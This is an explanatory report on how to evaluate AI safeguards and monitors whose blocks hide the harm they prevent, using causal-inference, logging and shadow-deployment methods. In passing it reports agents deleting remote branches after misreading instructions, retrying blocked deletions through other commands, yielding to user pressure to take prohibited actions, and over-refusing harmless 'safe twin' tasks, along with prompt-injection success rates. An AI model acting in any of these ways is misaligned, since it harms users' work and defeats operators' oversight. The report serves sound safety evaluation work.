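# Evaluating safeguards that prevent the outcomes needed to judge them

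## Why an effective safeguard hides the evidence that it was needed

In AI evaluation, a safeguard is any measure that blocks, refuses, replaces or stops what a system would otherwise do. Some safeguards are built into the model, as when a developer trains it to refuse certain requests. Others sit outside it, such as a monitor that scores requests, outputs or actions while the system runs and can trigger a block. A safeguard's operator has to judge whether it does enough good to justify the lost work and annoyed users. That requires comparing what happened with the safeguard to what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe because the safeguard prevented it. Lenders, courts and hospitals faced this problem long before anyone built AI agents, and many of the methods for dealing with it come from them.

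Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The company's monitor is meant to block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches.

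Anthropic's reasons for the block are good grounds for caution, but they would hold just as well if all those branches had been abandoned for years. To show that the block prevented a loss, someone would have to know whether any of them held a colleague's unfinished work and whether anyone had kept a copy. The example is adapted from Anthropic's log of real incidents, in one of which an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. The company can learn much more about the harm such a deletion causes from that incident than from a deletion its monitor stopped.

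### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the gap with potential outcomes, which are what would happen to one case under each possible decision. Y(allow) is the outcome if the monitor allows a proposed action, and Y(block) is the outcome if the monitor blocks it, where 1 means harm and 0 means no harm. The effect of the block is Y(block) − Y(allow), which equals −1 if the block prevented harm and 0 if it made no difference.

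Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this obstacle its usual name, the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". No one can observe the same unit's outcome both with and without a treatment. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one. Anyone can flick a light switch both ways, but concluding that the switch controls the light still requires assuming that the light was not going on and off by itself. Agent actions fall between these two cases. A command run on a disposable copy of a project is much like the switch, while an email to a stranger is more like the school year.

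Holland saw two ways around the problem. The first assumes that units, or moments, are alike enough for one to stand in for another. The second estimates an average effect over a population, rather than the effect on a single unit, by comparing units that got the treatment with units that did not. If a monitor blocks every action of a certain kind, there are no allowed actions of that kind from which to estimate the average of Y(allow).

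Y(block), the outcome if an action is blocked, is harder to determine for an AI agent than for a loan applicant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) treats the outcome of a denied loan as known and ignorable, since a borrower cannot default on a loan that does not exist. But after a denial, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer path, and the path it finds could also do damage. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sorts bail cases in a way that covers this possibility. Preventable cases end in misconduct only if the judge releases the person, risky cases end in misconduct either way, and safe cases never do. If a blocked agent reaches the same bad result by another route, the case is "risky" in this sense, and the block prevented nothing. The paper acknowledges that the right decision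 may depend on both outcomes, but it uses only the outcome under release because using both requires stronger assumptions. The usual measures of a monitor make the same simplification, since they define an action as harmful if it would cause harm when allowed.

### The table with an empty column

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which an agent proposes 100,000 actions and a monitor blocks 2,000 of them, a flag rate of 2%. Reviewers check a sample of the 98,000 allowed actions and estimate that about 100 of the 98,000 were harmful.

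| | Allowed (98,000) | Blocked (2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful if allowed | missed harm: about 100 | correct block: unknown |
| Harmless if allowed | correct pass: about 97,900 | wrongful block: unknown |

The operator knows that the blocked column adds up to 2,000 but has no outcomes to show how many of those actions are harmful. Every standard measure of a monitor depends on that number, *h*. Precision is the share of blocks that hit a harmful action, *h*/2,000. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, *h*/(*h* + 100). (Some developers report the false-negative rate instead, which is one minus recall.) The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks, (2,000 − *h*)/(99,900 − *h*).

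| Harmful among the 2,000 blocked | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 10% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 95% | 0% |

All three rows are consistent with what the operator has seen. In the first row, the monitor does about as well as blocking one action in fifty at random. About one in 980 allowed actions was harmful, so 2,000 random blocks would stop about two harmful actions. In the last row, the monitor never blocks a harmless action. The false-positive rate changes little across the rows because harmless actions are so numerous that even 2,000 wrongful blocks make up only 2% of them. A low false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence that the blocks were correct. In the middle row, the rate is 1.8% even though nine in ten blocks are mistakes.

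### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls data of this kind "selective labels", meaning that an earlier decision determines whose outcome is recorded. Its main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge has released that defendant. Pretrial risk assessment tools try to predict failure to appear, among other outcomes, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools.

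Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge chose between release without a deposit and cash bail, and saw an algorithm's recommendation only in a random subset of cases. Without the recommendation, the judge required cash in 238 of 943 cases, about a quarter. No one knows what those 238 people would have done if the judge had asked for no money. Some of them paid and went home, but the court learned only how they behaved with cash at stake. Such data can be used to estimate how often a judge released someone who then offended, but not how often a judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. A randomised trial can still reveal the difference between two ways of deciding.

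Lending has the same problem, but only for loans that were refused. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a microlending company that wanted to automate part of its loan decisions. It was easy to test the algorithm where it was stricter than the company's loan officers, because the officers had made the loans and the repayment records showed whether the borrowers defaulted as predicted. But there were no repayment records for applicants whom the officers had turned away and the algorithm would have approved. An operator with the logs of an old monitor is in much the same position. The operator can use them to test a stricter replacement, because the old monitor let through the additional actions that the new one would stop. The logs are of little use for testing a more lenient replacement, so an operator who suspects that a monitor blocks too much has the least data on the actions in dispute.

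The harm from errors also falls unevenly. D'Amour notes that a bad loan hurts the lender, who can observe it, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant, and nobody observes that. Similarly, harm that a monitor misses may turn up in an incident report, but when it wrongly blocks a user who then loses an hour's work, the operator may never hear of it.

Blocked cases can't be assumed to resemble allowed ones because, as Lakkaraju and colleagues explain, the cases with recorded outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. A judge, for example, decides whom to release partly on impressions that never enter the file. AI monitors have an advantage here, since operators usually know exactly which inputs an automated system received. This advantage is smaller if the monitor applies a fixed threshold, because it then blocks every action above a certain score and leaves no allowed action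 with the same score for comparison. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example of this kind, in which the deployed model accepts only one type of case and every accepted case has the same label, so the data collected contain nothing that could correct the model. The paper also mentions a medical version, where only patients whom a doctor sent for testing have a final diagnosis.

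### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose an operator has run a safeguard for a year and no harm has occurred. There are at least two possible explanations. One is that the threat would cause 10 harms a year without the safeguard, which stops 95% of them, so an average of 0.5 a year get through. If harms arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year with none is e^−0.5, or about 61%. Another explanation is that there is almost no threat, and only 0.01 harms a year would occur. The chance of a year with none is then e^−0.01, or about 99%.

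A quiet year is thus 0.99/0.61, or about 1.6, times as likely if there is almost no threat as if the threat is real. Under Bayes' rule, a person's prior odds are multiplied by this number, called the likelihood ratio. Someone who started at even odds ends up at 1.6 to 1, so a quiet year only raises their probability of "almost no threat" from 50% to about 62%.

| Share of real harms stopped | Chance of a quiet year if the threat is real | Likelihood ratio for "almost no threat" | Probability of "almost no threat", from even odds |
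|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 147 | 99% |
| 80% | 14% | 7.3 | 88% |
| 95% | 61% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% |

With a poor safeguard, a real threat would almost certainly have caused harm within the year, so a year without harm is evidence against a real threat. As the safeguard nears perfection, the ratio of the probabilities of a harm-free year under the two explanations nears 1. At 99.9% effectiveness, a real threat would also cause 0.01 harms a year, so the record cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart.

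Waiting helps, but how much depends on how effective the safeguard is. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds again, so with a 95% effective safeguard it takes about six quiet years to move from even odds to a 95% probability of "almost no threat". With a 99% effective one, it takes about 33. Both figures assume that neither the threat nor the safeguard changes in the meantime, which is a strong assumption for AI systems. Rare harms are even harder to judge, because a disaster that would strike once in ten years leaves about nine years in ten quiet even without a safeguard.

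Medicine has a rule of thumb, the rule of three, for estimating risk when no bad events have been recorded. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After *n* cases with no complication, for *n* above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/*n*. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without cardiac monitoring and sees no cardiac arrests. By the rule, the risk could still be as high as 3%. This hospital at least has the right kind of evidence, because it removed the monitoring and then observed the outcomes. If reviewers checked all 98,000 allowed actions in the running example and found no harm, the same rule would cap the risk for actions of that sort at about 1 in 33,000, but the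 cap would not apply to the 2,000 actions that the monitor blocked.

### Opposite mistakes

It is a mistake to read such a record as a reason to remove a safeguard just because nothing happened while it was in place. Emergency planners call this the preparedness paradox. The same problem came before the US Supreme Court in *Shelby County v. Holder*. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act required places with the worst records of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting laws, and the Court's 2013 ruling ended that requirement in practice. In her dissent, Ginsburg (2013) wrote that demanding as much evidence of violations as Congress had at the start would put Congress in a "catch-22". If the law worked, there would be less discrimination and opponents would call the law unnecessary, but if discrimination was still widespread, there would be little reason to renew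 a law that had failed.

Ginsburg was right that a working law would leave few violations on record. But a safeguard against a nonexistent threat would also have few, so a lack of violations alone can't show that a safeguard is needed. She also needed positive evidence, and much of what she cited was the number of voting changes that had been blocked. Between 1982 and 2006, the Justice Department stopped over 700 that it had judged discriminatory.

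The opposite mistake is to assume that a safeguard prevented a harm in every case it blocked. The Justice Department's count of objections is better evidence than most, because officials examined each change and, according to Congress, most objections included a finding of discriminatory intent. But it is still a count of official judgements about laws that never took effect. It is also easy to misread. Ginsburg pointed out that there were more objections from 1982 to 2004 (626) than from 1965 to 1982 (490), but the later period was longer, and the yearly rate was about the same in both, 28 or 29. Even if the yearly rate had risen, the cause could have been stricter officials rather than worse proposals.

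Makers of AI safeguards reason this way too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents one customer's denials, which occurred in about 10% of sessions, as evidence that the monitor is "doing real work". By the same reasoning, the monitor in the running example would have averted 2,000 harms, and so would a program that blocked one action in fifty at random.

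## Defining the missing outcome and where it is lost

An evaluator has to define harm before collecting any data, because the number of harms the 2,000 blocks averted depends partly on that definition. The missing outcome can be the text or action, its immediate effect, or harm in the world. A monitor usually checks the text or action, but operators install it to prevent harm in the world.

### Three levels of outcome

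Suppose someone who has taken one chemistry course asks a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas, and the chatbot refuses. The first missing outcome is the answer, which might have been accurate, wrong or no better than an encyclopedia entry. Its immediate effect would have been anything it taught the person to do that a search engine would not have. For harm to follow, the person would also have to want to hurt someone, get the materials, carry out the steps and release the gas near people.

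For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a language model and others used only a search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Expert-level instructions appeared across the domains, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological plans. A chemistry answer can therefore be expert-level without a confirmed benefit to the person who asked. The specialists graded only plans, so the grades don't show whether anyone could carry them out.

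In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with access to language models completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 with only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial gives some idea of what such a filter could have prevented. The difference in completion was not statistically significant, and because only nine people finished, the model group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the internet group's. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. On written and computer-based biology tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues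 (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. An evaluator could therefore judge the same kind of filter vital or useless, depending on which of these outcomes they chose to measure.

The gap also changes as models improve. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. It found that only 29 participants in the model group had used both the right DNA fragments and the right method for one task, and that the models had often given wrong advice. The original analysis had counted 56 participants as requesting the right fragments, of whom only 12 succeeded, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the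 2025 trial may understate what a filter prevents now.

A file deletion has the same three levels. An agent proposes to delete a folder, and the monitor blocks the command. Had the command run, the folder would have disappeared. If it held temporary files that the next build recreates, the deletion would have wasted a few minutes at most, but if it held the only copy of a month's results, someone would have lost a month's work. The command could be identical in both cases. Anthropic uses a severity scale on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a criterion that is easier to check in advance. An action has side effects if it changes something external, compared with doing nothing, and the agent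 alone can't undo the change freely and at once. That rule would identify a sent email or a database write as having side effects, but it would not show whether the email did any damage.

The agent's account is poor evidence even of the immediate effect. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many turns, Asif, Amiri and colleagues check the executed command and the resulting change in the files' sharing settings to confirm that an agent shared a report. They do not accept the agent's statement as proof.

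Incident reporting uses similar terms. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates actual harms ("AI incidents") from potential dangers ("AI hazards"), and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. A blocked deletion is a near miss only if the folder mattered and is otherwise a false alarm, but a log of blocks looks the same in both cases.

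### Five questions that need different data

**Was this particular block justified?** The answer depends on whether "justified" means that policy prohibited the action or that the block prevented harm. Asif and colleagues call a refusal correct if the policy in force prohibited the action, and an over-refusal if the policy permitted it. A reviewer can often decide that from the log. If a confidential report may not leave the company without approval and there was no approval, the refusal was correct, even if sending the report would have done no harm. Whether the block prevented harm depends on Y(allow) for that single case, which can't be determined from an average. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an action can be better on average and still leave many individuals worse off than the alternative would have.

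An evaluator can find out how much harm the monitor misses by examining the 98,000 allowed actions, whose outcomes exist even if nobody has looked at them. This requires no information about the blocked actions.

**How much harmless work does it block?** In the running example the answer is 2,000 − *h*, where *h* is the unknown number of harmful actions among the blocked ones. An evaluator can do without the missing outcomes by building test cases that are harmless by design. Asif and colleagues make "safe twins", which keep the task but change the detail that made it unsafe, for example by sending the confidential report to an authorised colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused 16% of these. But a rate measured on constructed cases applies to real traffic only if the real harmless cases resemble them. The effect of each error also matters. According to Anthropic, a wrongful block in Claude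 Code usually means one retry for the agent, so 1,800 wrongful blocks need not mean 1,800 failed tasks.

**What is the net effect of a block once the system reacts?** Suppose an agent always responds to a block by trying the same deletion once more with a different command. If nothing checks the second attempt, blocking the first prevents no harm. If the second attempt has a 50% chance of being blocked, blocking the first prevents the harm half the time. If the monitor stops every attempt, it prevents the harm, but the log shows two blocks for one averted loss.

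In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) define three separate effects: that of a single intervention when later ones are still decided at random, that of a single intervention when no more follow, and that of a whole policy compared with never intervening. Adding up the effects of single interventions does not generally give the policy's effect, because each intervention changes what the agent proposes next. Estimating these effects requires runs that continue to the end, with a random decision at each step about whether to intervene. Sawarni and colleagues collected 2,280 such runs in a simulated shop's customer service, where the intervention was a second model's review of a proposed command.

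Users' reactions can undo much of a safeguard's apparent effect. Asif and colleagues found that when simulated users kept pressing agents that had at first refused, the agents went on to take the prohibited action in 5% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Real people also persist, and in a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

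**What would happen if the safeguard disappeared for everyone?** Releasing one blocked action can't answer this, because the monitor still covers the other 99,999 and users and attackers still expect it. If the monitor were removed, they would change what they ask for, so the 100,000 proposed actions would be different. Answering the question requires comparing whole groups or periods with and without the safeguard.

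### Five points of suppression

How much of the missing outcome an evaluator can recover depends on when the safeguard acted.

| Point of suppression | What still exists | What can be regenerated | What never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request blocked before generation | The request and the monitor's score | Answers the model might have given | The answer to this user and any use of it |
| Finished output withheld | The exact text | Little needs regenerating; experts can grade or test the text | The reader's response to it |
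| Proposed action not executed | The exact command and, if saved, the state of the system | The immediate effect, by running the command on a copy | The change to the live system and its consequences for people |
| Run terminated | The steps so far and, if saved, the state at the stop | Possible continuations | The later actions and their effects |
| Behaviour removed by training | The trained model's response and perhaps an earlier version of the model | Responses from a version without that training | What the untrained model would have done for these users |

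The chemistry refusal could belong in the first, second or last row, and the available evidence differs for each. If a filter withheld a finished answer, a chemist can read that answer and say whether it was correct. If the filter stopped the request, the operator can send it to the model again in isolation, but the model may answer differently each time, so the result is a sample of what it might have written. If training produced the refusal, there may be no record of a block.

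One regenerated result is seldom enough. Asif and colleagues ran each of their test set-ups repeatedly and counted those that produced at least one unsafe outcome. The share rose from 3% with one run to 11% with ten for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 23% to 51% for GPT-4o. They also label each alternative branch by whether they ran it, established its result by a fixed rule or estimated it, and they do not treat an estimate as equivalent to a run.

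What an evaluator can learn about the blocked deletion depends largely on what the operator saved. Claude Code's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the output those commands return. A log of only the monitor's input could therefore contain the deletion command but not the list of files it would have deleted. An evaluator could use that log to check whether the monitor followed its rules, but not to find out what the command would have destroyed.

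### The running example and its comparison condition

In the running example, the 100,000 proposed actions are a coding agent's commands over one month. An action counts as harmful if letting it run, with the monitor still checking everything else, would within 30 days destroy or disclose something that its owner had not agreed to lose and could not restore within a day. This puts the outcome at the third level, harm in the world. For the comparison that follows, we assume that 200 of the blocked actions are harmful, in addition to the 100 or so harmful actions that were allowed, for a total of about 300. We ignore any reaction to a block.

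The potential outcomes for each action compare blocking it with letting it run, but an operator who gave up the monitor might well replace it with something else. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an institution would do without a predictive tool, such as leaving bail to a judge's discretion. For a coding agent, the alternative to a monitor is often a person who approves each command.

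Anthropic has tested how well people do this. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request for permission. Approving the command did not run it, so the test measured how people judged commands, not how much harm resulted. The testers rejected 143 commands: 137 of the 937 that the monitor blocked and 6 of the 116 that it allowed. At those rates, people in the running example would stop about 29 of the 200 harmful actions that the monitor blocks and about 5 of the 100 that it misses, leaving about 266 of the 300.

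The table compares the monitor, which lets 100 harmful actions through, with this and three other alternatives. The figures for the weaker monitor and for careful approval are invented.

| What would replace the monitor | Harmful actions that would get through | Harms the monitor prevents by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 200 |
| A weaker monitor that stops 120 harmful actions | 180 | 80 |
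| Human approval at the rates in Anthropic's test | about 266 | about 166 |
| Careful human approval that stops 270 | 30 | −70 |

The monitor lets through 70 more harmful actions than careful approval would. Anthropic similarly describes an early version of its monitor, which missed 17% of a small set of real dangerous actions, as a substantial improvement for someone running the agent with no checks but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people whose own work is at risk. Real users also differ in how they check actions, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. If that quarter would have had no safeguard and the rest had approval at the testers' rates, the monitor would prevent about 174 harms.

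The number of wrongful blocks added by the monitor also depends on what it is compared with. Compared with no monitor, it prevents 200 harms and wrongly blocks 1,800 actions. If the weaker monitor blocks 500 actions, 380 of them harmless, then choosing the stronger one prevents 80 more harms but wrongly blocks 1,420 more actions. An operator could reasonably prefer the stronger monitor to no monitor and still choose the weaker one.

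Even "no safeguard" needs a definition, because switching off a monitor leaves the model's own training in place. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm working for Anthropic, tried attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. With the monitors off, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models. With each company's monitor on, the figures were 5.83% and zero. OpenAI's monitor thus cut the success rate by 13.2 percentage points and Anthropic's by 0.09. Anthropic's reduction was smaller, even though its final rate was lower, because almost no attacks succeeded without its monitor.

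An evaluator should therefore write down the comparison before seeing the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for specifying the population, treatment, comparator and outcome before data collection begins. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* goes further by specifying the safe alternative to each action in a contract, so that the operator can't choose a convenient one afterwards. Otherwise, the operator in the running example could report 200 prevented harms and leave out the comparison in which the monitor does worse.

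## Recording what a safeguard would have done without letting it act

In the running example, 98,000 of the 100,000 actions go ahead whether the monitor is on or off. An operator who switched it off for a random half of tasks and compared the halves would mostly be comparing tasks it could not have affected. Counterfactual logging means recording what a safeguard would have decided when it did not act. Here, the monitor scores every action in both halves but blocks actions in only one, which lets the operator pick out the tasks the monitor could have affected.

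### Ghost ads

Online advertisers have a similar problem. For example, a shoe company may want to know how many visits to its website its ads cause. An ad platform randomly assigns users to a treatment group, who can see the ad, or a control group, who can't. Many people in the treatment group never see it, because they browse little or because the platform shows it more often to people who seem likely to buy shoes. Comparing only those who saw the ad with the whole control group would be biased, since they were already keener on shoes. Comparing the two whole groups avoids this bias but is imprecise, because the share of users who see a given ad can be 3% or less.

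To test an ad for shoes, say, some advertisers have shown the control group a charity's ad instead and compared the people who saw it with those who saw the shoe ad. But modern platforms learn who clicks on each ad, so the two ads soon reach different kinds of people. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, proposed a cheaper method that avoids this bias. When someone in the control group loads a page, the platform auctions the space as usual, without the shoe ad, and shows the winner. It also simulates an auction that includes the shoe ad. If the shoe ad would have won, the platform records a "ghost ad" for that user. The evaluator can then compare treatment users who saw the shoe ad with control users who would have seen it.

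A website can still reject an ad after the auction, and the platform can't tell which ghost ads a website would have rejected. Johnson and colleagues therefore run the same simulation in both groups and record its prediction for everyone. Let T = 1 for the treatment group, G = 1 for users whom the simulation predicts will see the ad, X = 1 for users who really see it, and Y be the outcome. The estimated effect is

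(E[Y | G = 1, T = 1] − E[Y | G = 1, T = 0]) / Pr(X = 1 | G = 1, T = 1)

If 12% of predicted users in the treatment group visit the website, against 10% in the control group, and 80% of those in the treatment group saw the ad, the effect of seeing the ad is 2/0.8, or 2.5 percentage points. Comparing users who saw the ad in the treatment group with predicted users in the control group is a mistake. If the simulation predicts 10% too many users, 1,000 people are compared with 1,100, which brings back the selection bias. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a monitor whose blocks sometimes fail because of a timeout. The evaluator should select cases in both groups by the logged verdict, not by whether a block took effect.

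The two groups are comparable only up to the first ad. In the retailer's campaign studied by Johnson and colleagues, the platform stopped showing ads to people who bought something, so any purchase the ads caused changed which ads that person saw next. Similarly, the first time a monitor blocks an agent, it changes what the agent proposes afterwards. An evaluator should therefore find the first action in each task that the monitor blocked or would have blocked, and compare everything that follows.

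### Less noise from the same data

Suppose an operator randomly divides 20,000 coding tasks into two equal groups. The monitor enforces its decisions in one group and only logs them in the other. It finds something to block in 2% of tasks, or 200 per group. The table shows invented counts of unfinished tasks.

| | Unfinished, monitor enforcing | Unfinished, monitor logging only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
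| Tasks with a block or would-be block (200 per group) | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| All other tasks (9,800 per group) | 1,930 | 1,985 | −55 |
| All tasks | 2,010 | 2,025 | −15 |

The monitor caused about 40 tasks to fail, but the totals make it look as if it prevented 15 failures. The difference of 55 in the middle row is chance, since the monitor did nothing in those tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the number of extra failures is about −126 to 96 using all tasks, and about 22 to 58 using only the 200 tasks per group in the top row. The variance is about 40 times smaller using only the top row, so the operator would need about 40 times as many tasks to get the same precision from the totals.

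*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard way to calculate the overall effect: multiply the effect among affected cases by their share of all cases. Here that is 20 percentage points times 2%, or 0.4 points. The paper's rule of thumb is that the variance falls by a factor of one over that share, so about 20 if the share is 5%. In the retailer's campaign, the variances fell by factors of 5.9 to 16.4.

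Counterfactual logging helps much less with measuring prevented harm, when harm is rare, than with measuring lost work. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) notes that users who trigger a feature tend to be more alike than users in general, which makes it more useful to exclude the others. Flagged actions are less alike than other actions, at least in whether they do harm. At the running example's rates, 20 of the 200 flagged tasks in the logging-only group would end in harm, along with about 10 of the other 9,800 tasks in each group. Dropping the unflagged tasks only about halves the variance, because the flagged tasks account for nearly half of it.

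The method also assumes that the monitor has no effect on tasks in which it finds nothing to block. If its checks slow every task down, the evaluator has to measure the delay across all tasks.

An operator who forgot to log verdicts in the comparison group can sometimes recover or estimate them later. Deng and colleagues use what they know about each user to estimate who would have triggered the feature, which cut the variance by a factor of 60 in one real experiment. If the operator saved a monitor's inputs, rerunning the same version on them is usually simpler.

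### What the log must hold

| What to log | What an evaluator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Everything the monitor received as input | Run another monitor on the same case |
| The proposed output or action, even if blocked | Judge whether the block was correct, or test the action on a copy |
| The score, including for allowed cases | Work out what another threshold would have blocked |
| The threshold in force | Tell a change in the traffic from a change in the setting |
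| The versions of the model and the monitor | Tell a change in users' behaviour from a software update |
| The release probability, meaning the known chance that a case the safeguard would block is allowed through | Weight released cases so that they stand for the ones that stayed blocked |
| The state at that moment, such as files, permissions and conversation | Run the blocked action or continue a stopped task |

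Only some of these gaps can be filled later. An evaluator who has the inputs and the old monitor can recompute the scores. But the information is lost if the release probability varied from case to case and nobody recorded it, or if the files have since changed.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a logging system they built at Microsoft after seeing such failures. Editors of the news site MSN sometimes override the algorithm that chooses articles to keep a breaking story in a fixed position, and typical systems record only the editors' choice. Separate processes also update user information, so the stored version may later differ from the one the algorithm used. The Microsoft system records the context, the choice and its probability when the decision is made, then adds the outcome later. It waits equally long for every outcome,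 because otherwise the data would favour choices whose results arrive quickly. In the running example, where harm can take up to 30 days to appear, a count after five days would include deletions noticed at once but miss leaks that surfaced later.

Agent logs can also miss blocked commands if they start an entry only when a tool runs. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, requires a decision record for every attempted tool call and a final "cancelled" entry for every denied one. The log also has to connect the steps of each task, or nobody can find the first step the safeguard would have blocked. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) does not count isolated records of model or tool calls as logging of a whole run.

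A model's name also doesn't reliably identify what ran, because providers change model weights and routing without notice, according to *NovaFabric* (2026). The auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model that the researcher requested and the one that the provider reports. Asking a model later why it made a decision is no substitute for these records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes such questioning from replay, which means making the decision again from the same recorded inputs. It also recommends keeping runs that an analyst excludes, such as timeouts, along with the reason for excluding them. If a monitor tends to time out on long, complicated tasks, dropping the timeouts would make the traffic look easier than it was. Logging this much puts privacy at risk, since the inputs may contain users' code and correspondence.

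### Shadow deployment

A shadow deployment applies counterfactual logging to all live traffic, so the safeguard never acts on any of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after offline tests, simulation and replay, and before a limited release in which the new system controls a small share of cases. For an AI monitor, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. The operator fixes the monitor's version and threshold, and decides in advance what result would justify enforcement.
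2. The system sends the monitor a copy of each request, output or action, with the same information and time limit that it would have when enforcing. Neither the user nor the agent learns the verdict.
3. The log records every score, not just those above the threshold.
4. Reviewers examine the flagged cases and, after a fixed wait, record what happened.
5. The operator adjusts the threshold if necessary, checks the new setting on fresh traffic and starts enforcing on a small share of cases.

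If the monitor in the running example ran in shadow mode for the month, all 100,000 actions would go ahead. The operator could follow the 2,000 flagged actions and find that 200 were harmful and 1,800 harmless, which would fill in the empty blocked column. To estimate recall, the operator would still have to check a sample of the unflagged actions. Collecting this information would mean allowing the 200 harms that enforcement would have prevented.

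Some monitors check a response as the model writes it and stop it partway. In a shadow run, the model finishes the response, so a reviewer can see whether the rest was harmful. But a shadow run doesn't test whether the block itself works, and a block can fail to stop a response that has been flagged. During one test of Anthropic's classifiers, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the content. A shadow run also doesn't show how users and agents behave once blocks begin.

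### The Constitutional Classifiers++ run

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are monitors trained on synthetic examples of content that a written set of rules allows or forbids. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a new version in shadow on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In the first stage, a probe screened every exchange. The probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and uses very little compute. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, where a separate language model also scored the exchange and the system combined the two scores. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated.

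Cunningham and colleagues call the new system's rate of 0.05% substantially lower than the earlier system's 0.38%, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the drop at 87%. But the paper's own table gives the last generation a rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop only 32%. The two drops differ because the 0.38% and 0.073% come from different measurements.

| Rate | System | Traffic | What the rate counts |
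|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 2025 version, chemical weapons only | 5,000 stored Claude.ai conversations | Refusals added to those of the model alone |
| 0.073% | Last generation, as implemented for the 2026 paper | First week after deployment | Queries refused |
| 0.050% | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Sonnet 4.5, one month in shadow | Queries flagged |

The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who ran their classifiers on a random sample of past conversations. It amounts to about 19 conversations, and Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says the increase was not statistically significant. The two studies also used different models, and one counted conversations while the other counted queries. Within the 2025 paper, the rate depended heavily on the settings. A version of the improved classifiers that covered biological,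 radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones had a rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, and an early prototype refused about 44%.

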